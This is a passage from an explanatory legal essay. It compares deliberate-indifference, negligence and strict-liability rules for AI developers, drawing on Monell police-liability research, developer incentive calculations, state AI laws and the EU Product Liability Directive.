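Congress can override state law, and some members have tried to do so for AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) discussed the moratorium while the Senate was considering it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for proposals for a national law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must obey state AI laws until Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

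No federal statute had displaced California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act when Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in July 2026. Crowell & Moring concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had essentially created a national framework "even without federal action." The RISE Act would have displaced state liability law in the cases it covered, but Congress did not pass it.

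Section 230, a federal law, could block some private suits. It protects companies from liability for information that someone else provided, so it applies more clearly to a user's Instagram post than to a reply ChatGPT composes. Kuhl's ruling in *K.G.M.* helps plaintiffs who challenge a product's design, but it is only a trial judge's decision, and Meta expects an appeals court to overturn it.

### What a deliberate indifference statute would need

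No current law makes a developer liable to victims specifically for deliberate indifference. A legislature that wanted such a law could borrow most of it from the cases, but it would have to settle several questions that judges have left open:

- **A list of wrongs.** The statute should name the outcomes a developer may not disregard, such as conduct by a model that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Rhode Island's S0358, as AI Frontiers describe it, offers a way around arguments about a machine's intentions. If the wrong normally requires a mental state, courts would presume that the AI had it, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption.
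- **Notice.** A developer would have notice if it knew of a substantial risk of one of those outcomes or if the risk was obvious. The statute should count test results and earlier incidents, and it should measure the risk across the whole deployment rather than in a single conversation.
- **Attribution.** The developer would know what its employees learn in their jobs. If it assigns nobody to read warnings, a court would ask what a person in that job would have learned.
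- **Response.** The developer would be liable if its response was clearly unreasonable in view of how severe the harm could be, how likely it was and how easily the developer could reduce it. Continuing to rely on a safeguard after learning that it fails would ordinarily count as clearly unreasonable.
- **Causation.** The victim would have to show that a reasonable response would probably have prevented her injury. If the developer had failed to keep the model version or the logs needed to test this, it would have to prove the opposite.
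- **Remedies.** Victims could sue for compensation, and the attorney general could seek penalties when harm is spread thinly across many people.

The notice provision would need careful drafting. If a statute used only the word "recklessly," as SB 3444 did, courts might require proof that someone actually knew of the danger. A legislature that wants the *Canton* version has to expressly include obvious risks. It also has to decide whether a very small chance of an enormous disaster counts as a substantial risk.

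The legislature should specify whether victims can still sue developers for negligence and defective products, and this might be the statute's most important provision. If they can, the statute would mainly help people whom negligence law now leaves out, such as those who lose money to a model's fraud. If deliberate indifference became the only basis for suing a developer, the statute would take away claims that the families suing OpenAI are already bringing.

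## Effects on safety compared with negligence and strict liability

Cities are not vicariously liable under Section 1983, and courts adopted deliberate indifference to preserve that rule. Companies, however, share liability for their employees' negligence, as Choi notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). A developer would therefore be liable if an engineer carelessly switched off a filter that protects suicidal users, even if no manager knew. The developer also owes its own duty of reasonable care, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Replacing these rules with deliberate indifference would narrow developers' liability and give them less reason to be careful.

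Many people who study the Monell rule for cities want to abolish it. Joanna Schwartz (2025), in *Monell's Untapped Potential*, notes that scholars and members of both parties in Congress have proposed making cities vicariously liable, although only New Mexico has passed such a law, which covers violations of the state's own constitution. The historical argument for the rule is also weak, because the Sherman amendment concerned riots by private citizens and cities were already liable for many acts of their employees. It would be odd to extend a disputed reading of an old statute to companies it was not written for.

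### Where a lenient standard could still be useful

The objection does not apply if deliberate indifference supplements negligence. Victims could still sue a careless developer for compensation, and proof of indifference would bring further consequences, such as a penalty or personal liability for executives. Punitive damages already work much like this, so the change would matter only if it covered people or harms that punitive damages don't.

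A more ambitious defense is that negligence is too harsh on careful developers, because juries judge their testing in hindsight. Developers also receive only part of the benefit of what they build. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks a model for code that probably has a legitimate purpose but could also injure someone. A developer that feared liability might make the model refuse, and many harmless users would lose a useful service.

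Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can handle this problem. Before trial, judges can rule that a developer owed no duty in a certain type of case, or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Choi suggests judging developers by the customs of their profession, as courts do with doctors, so a developer who follows a respected minority approach would not be negligent. Both proposals would change the law less than deliberate indifference, which would also excuse practices that no respectable engineer would defend, if the danger was neither known nor obvious.

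The standard is most useful where victims have no negligence claim, as is common with purely financial losses. A legislature that found Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care too broad could make developers liable for such losses only if they were deliberately indifferent, without taking away anyone's existing claim. For example, a small business that paid a penalty because of a model's bad tax advice could sue if the developer knew that the model regularly invented exemptions but did nothing about it.

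### Three safety budgets

Ramakrishnan compares the incentives under negligence and strict liability with an invented example. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The developer can buy one of three safety regimes. The expected harm is the chance of disaster multiplied by $200 billion.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm avoided by this step |
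|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step benefits society by more than it costs. Even the step from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one avoids more than $5 of expected harm for each extra dollar spent. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so a 1 percent chance of disaster creates only $50 million in expected liability for the developer and $2 billion in expected harm to everyone else.

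The next table shows the developer's own expected cost (safety spending plus expected liability). It assumes that victims can prove causation and ignores the slight effect of safety spending on the developer's assets. Under negligence, the result depends on which regime a court would consider reasonable care.

| Safety regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court expects the advanced regime | Negligence, if the court expects the comprehensive regime | Deliberate indifference, if the basic regime is enough |
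|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cheapest choice | Basic | Advanced | Basic | Basic |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime. Upgrading to the advanced regime would cost $40 million but reduce its expected liability by only $25 million, because it could never pay for most of the harm that the upgrade prevents. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced regime if the court required it, because the same $40 million would then eliminate all of its expected liability, saving it $50 million.

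Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. With his numbers, however, the incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime is too weak. If the court expects that regime, the developer does better to adopt the basic one and risk liability, at an expected cost of $60 million, than to spend $200 million on compliance. Raising the standard of care could therefore reduce the care the developer takes.

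Deliberate indifference also leads to the basic regime, but it leaves victims worse off than strict liability does. If the disaster happened, they would get nothing, whereas under strict liability they would at least share the developer's $5 billion. However, a court might decide that stopping at the basic regime was clearly unreasonable when another $40 million would have avoided $1 billion in expected harm. A developer that expected this ruling would choose the advanced regime, as it would under a negligence rule that required that regime.

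The standards differ more for a richer developer. If it has $50 billion, strict liability makes the comprehensive regime the cheapest choice, at $250 million compared with $300 million for the advanced regime and $510 million for the basic one. Negligence would lead to the same choice if the court expected the comprehensive regime. Under deliberate indifference, the developer would still buy the basic regime for $10 million, because that is enough to avoid liability however wealthy it is. The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion, so strict liability may work better for them than Ramakrishnan's example suggests.

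Real companies do not calculate this neatly. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practices will help protect it from ruin, an argument they cannot make under strict liability. Lawyers could make a similar argument under deliberate indifference, but only for avoiding a clearly unreasonable response.

Any of these rules can also reduce safety after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. This is one reason Ramakrishnan thinks liability cannot replace regulation.

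### The incentive not to know

If liability depends on what a developer knew, the developer has a reason to know less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million in harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $2 million, and a fix costs $30 million and would reduce the harm to $20 million. Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million. With it, the expected cost of the test, the fix and the remaining harm is $7 million, so the developer ought to run the test. Whether it would depends on the rule:

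- Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $10 million if it skips the test and $7 million if it runs it. It runs the test.
- Under deliberate indifference that requires actual knowledge, it pays nothing if it skips the test. Running the test would cost it an expected $5 million, including the possible fix. It skips the test.
- Under deliberate indifference that treats skipping an obviously needed test as notice, it expects to pay $10 million if it skips the test and $5 million if it runs it. It runs the test.

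Ramakrishnan argues that every form of tort liability creates this problem to some extent. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products. A test report can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused her injury, and it can show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. He finds this especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

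In his view, strict liability would solve the problem only partly at best, because juries may still award more against a company that knew of a danger. Suppose the test report in the example would triple what the developer pays for any harm that remains after the fix, from $20 million to $60 million. Testing would then cost the developer an expected $11 million, compared with $10 million for skipping the test, so the developer would be better off not testing even under strict liability.

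Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to a company. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, victims may be able to identify it from the developer's logs. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to choose the release that is harder to trace. Under negligence, however, a jury may find that choosing the riskier release was careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

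His argument does not show that strict liability is as bad as a rule based on actual knowledge. A strictly liable developer pays for a flaw whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it has some reason to look. But as Choi points out, strict liability brings out useful safety information only if the developer knows how to avoid the harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise it is only a penalty, which might still be desirable if the model should not have been on the market.

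Police departments can benefit from ignorance too. In *Stanfield v. City of Lima* (2018), a man alleged that three Ohio officers had assaulted him and cited eight earlier complaints against one of them. The city had cleared the officer every time, so a federal appeals court held that the complaints did not prove a pattern. The man argued that a city that ignores its officers' violations will have no record of them. According to Schwartz, the court called this point "well taken" but still ruled against him. By the same reasoning, a developer could protect itself by marking every user's complaint as unfounded.

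As a partial remedy, courts could treat a developer's failure to test for an obvious risk as notice of that risk. This would cover developers that never suspected a particular flaw, whom the rule on willful blindness does not reach. Courts have applied similar reasoning to cities. In *Cox v. District of Columbia* (1993), Washington's civilian board for police complaints had a backlog of about 1,000 of 1,742 complaints. A federal judge held that leaving so many uninvestigated was deliberate indifference, and an appeals court agreed. According to Schwartz, every federal appeals circuit now accepts that failing to investigate complaints can make a city liable.

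Legislatures could do more. Ramakrishnan suggests that they consider extra damages or penalties for a developer that wrongfully causes harm if it also:

- failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident;
- did not hire competent, credibly independent experts to look for that kind of risk; or
- left out a concrete precaution that a comparable developer was using and that might have prevented a catastrophe.

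He also raises the possibility of making officers and directors personally liable after some catastrophes. But he doubts that any of this would fully offset the incentive to avoid knowledge, and he wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. Mandatory testing seems the most reliable remedy, since a developer could not avoid bad results by skipping the test. It could still choose easy tests, so outsiders should help design them. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help, depending on what the auditors examine.

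### How often claims against cities succeed

American courts have applied deliberate indifference to cities for more than three decades, so policing is the best source of evidence on how the standard works. *Municipal Immunity* (Schwartz, 2023) examined the court records of 1,183 police misconduct suits filed in 2011 and 2012 in five federal districts in California, Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. In 955 of them, the plaintiff sued a local government that had a chance to challenge the claim under the Monell rule.

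Local governments filed 661 such challenges in 514 cases. Judges rejected only 115 of them, or 17.4 percent, in whole or in part. They granted 231 because the plaintiff had not met the requirements of the Monell rule and 142 for other reasons. They never decided the other 173 on the merits, often because the case had settled.

Only 19 claims against local governments reached trial, and plaintiffs won three of them. An appeals court reversed one verdict, and the parties settled the other two cases after trial. In one of the settled cases, a mentally ill woman had died in the custody of a Florida sheriff's department. Few defendants will give a plaintiff evidence of notice as clear as the sheriff's testimony. He said he knew mentally ill people came into the jail "all the time" and conceded that the jail was not legally qualified to receive them.

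These results do not isolate the effect of deliberate indifference. The study includes claims about unconstitutional policies and customs as well as poor training, and it has no comparison group of cities liable for negligence. Some claims probably failed because lawyers wrote them badly. In a separate review of 108 complaints, Nancy Leong and two colleagues found that 56.5 percent left out a basic element of a claim against a city. Of the 955 claims in the study, 491 ended in a settlement or voluntary dismissal, so many plaintiffs may have received money without a ruling.

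A harder problem for plaintiffs is getting evidence. To survive a motion to dismiss, they need plausible facts about training, earlier incidents and what officials knew, but much of this is in the city's files, which they usually cannot demand until the motion is denied. Someone suing an AI developer would have the same difficulty, because the company holds the test results and incident reports.

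Losing a deliberate indifference claim could be worse for a person harmed by AI than for a victim of police violence. In an earlier study, Schwartz found that local governments paid 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs received in police misconduct cases, because they almost always cover judgments and settlements against individual officers. A victim can therefore often get the city's money without proving that the city was indifferent. Someone harmed by a model has no officer to sue, so if deliberate indifference were her only claim against the developer and it failed, she might get nothing.

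### Whether institutions learn from being sued

Liability can improve safety only if someone inside the institution responds to it. Schwartz's *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) found that police officials rarely had much useful information about suits against their own officers. Only six of the 26 law enforcement agencies she studied, all under some form of outside oversight, regularly investigated the allegations in lawsuits or reviewed the evidence that lawyers had gathered. In some of the others, lawyers defended each suit, an insurer or the city's central budget paid, and the department never looked into what had happened.

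Schwartz later obtained new information about 20 of the 26 and reported that nine of these claimed to do such reviews regularly, although officials in some of those places doubted this. She also contacted police oversight officials in 57 other places. Of the 36 who replied, 17 said that someone investigated lawsuit allegations or reviewed the evidence, and 19 said that no one did. Departments without outside oversight probably do less, so these figures may be too optimistic.

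Reviewing lawsuits can be worth the effort. Portland's police found a cluster of suits over blows to the head by night-shift officers at one station. After retraining and closer supervision, both the blows and the suits declined. But getting departments to do these reviews is difficult. Schwartz warns that if courts began holding cities liable for ignoring lawsuits, some departments might adopt a minimal review policy that satisfied judges and changed little.

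Hospitals behave differently from police departments. From 35 interviews and a survey of more than 400 people who work on risk and patient safety, Schwartz found that most hospitals make some effort to learn from lawsuits. One hospital noticed several suits over blood clots in the lungs and changed its practices, and its risk manager reported that injuries and claims fell. *Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz, 2015) attributes the difference to the fact that hospitals generally want to improve, regard lawsuits as a useful source of information, and have staff who can analyze them. Most police departments seem to lack these conditions.

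An AI developer probably has more in common with a hospital. It pays its own legal costs, can hire analysts, and can search its logs for conversations like the one in a complaint. Product makers have also learned from suits. An engineer working for a plaintiff suing General Motors discovered that someone had quietly changed the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, which led to a recall of 2.6 million cars.

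Hospitals face negligence claims, so their record is weak evidence that negligence liability improves safety. The liability standard may not explain the difference between hospitals and police departments, which also have different regulators, staff and budgets. Lawsuits are an incomplete source of information for any institution, since most injured people never sue. In a 2002 national survey, only 1.3 percent of people who thought the police had improperly used force against them had sued.

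### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who criticized Illinois's SB 3444, wants strict liability for advanced AI. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that negligence has "no purchase" on dangerous behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent, because courts ask which additional precaution the defendant should have taken. A developer could take every known precaution, release its model and leave victims to bear the cost of any resulting harm. Under strict liability, it would have to count that cost when deciding whether to release the model.

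Economists make the same argument about driving. A truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger, but a court will not find him negligent if he drives carefully. Strict liability would make him weigh the scenery against the added risk.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that argues nobody could have predicted what its model would do. He is probably right if the developer knew that a large risk remained. But if the developer had good reason to think the risk was small and the benefits were large, negligence would leave victims without compensation. Deliberate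 indifference would do the same, and would also excuse many releases that a jury would find careless.

Weil also thinks negligence makes causation too hard to prove, because the victim must show that a particular lapse caused her injury. For example, among Ramakrishnan's three safety budgets, the advanced regime halves the risk that remains under the basic one, so it would have had exactly a 50 percent chance of preventing a given disaster. That is just short of "more likely than not," so victims who blamed the developer for stopping at the basic regime could lose. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that the model caused the disaster.

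Courts sometimes relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A court could make the same inference against a deliberately indifferent developer. However, a court that borrowed the deliberate indifference standard from cases against cities might also borrow the strict approach to causation in *Bryan County*.

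The strongest objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful models. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial AI development. But as Ramakrishnan notes, a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular request. If the developer pays for every misuse of a piece of code and earns nothing extra from the harmless uses, it will still want the model to refuse to write it.

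Strict liability could instead be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The boundary would be hard to draw, since capabilities lie on a continuum from finding flaws in simple software, to finding them in complex software, to attacking a power grid. American judges are also unlikely to adopt such a rule soon. Courts apply strict liability to activities such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives, but they rarely add new ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically do not apply it to manufacturers of dangerous objects after a sale. Product liability may reach developers sooner, although in many states its tests partly depend on reasonable care.

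To address disasters too large for a developer to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with the basic regime has a 1 percent chance of causing $195 billion in harm that it could not pay for, an expected cost of $1.95 billion. If a smaller warning accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, it would have to bring $19.5 billion in punitive damages to cover that cost, but the developer has only $5 billion. The proposal therefore works better if warning accidents are common or the developer has to carry a great deal of insurance.

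### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the developer was careless or knew of the defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

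Several provisions reduce the advantage a company gains from ignorance and secrecy. If a victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

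Under the directive, a company has a defense if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states can restrict this defense. The unpredictable failures Weil discusses could therefore go uncompensated in some countries. But the defense depends on what experts could have discovered, not on what the company knew, so a developer gains no protection by skipping a test that would have revealed the problem.

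The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the business that received bad tax advice would have no claim under it. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Developers often sell the same model in Europe and the United States, so precautions they take because of European law could protect Americans too. A lenient American rule would then save developers money on American claims without making them much less careful. This protection may be modest, though, because European courts usually award much less than American juries do.
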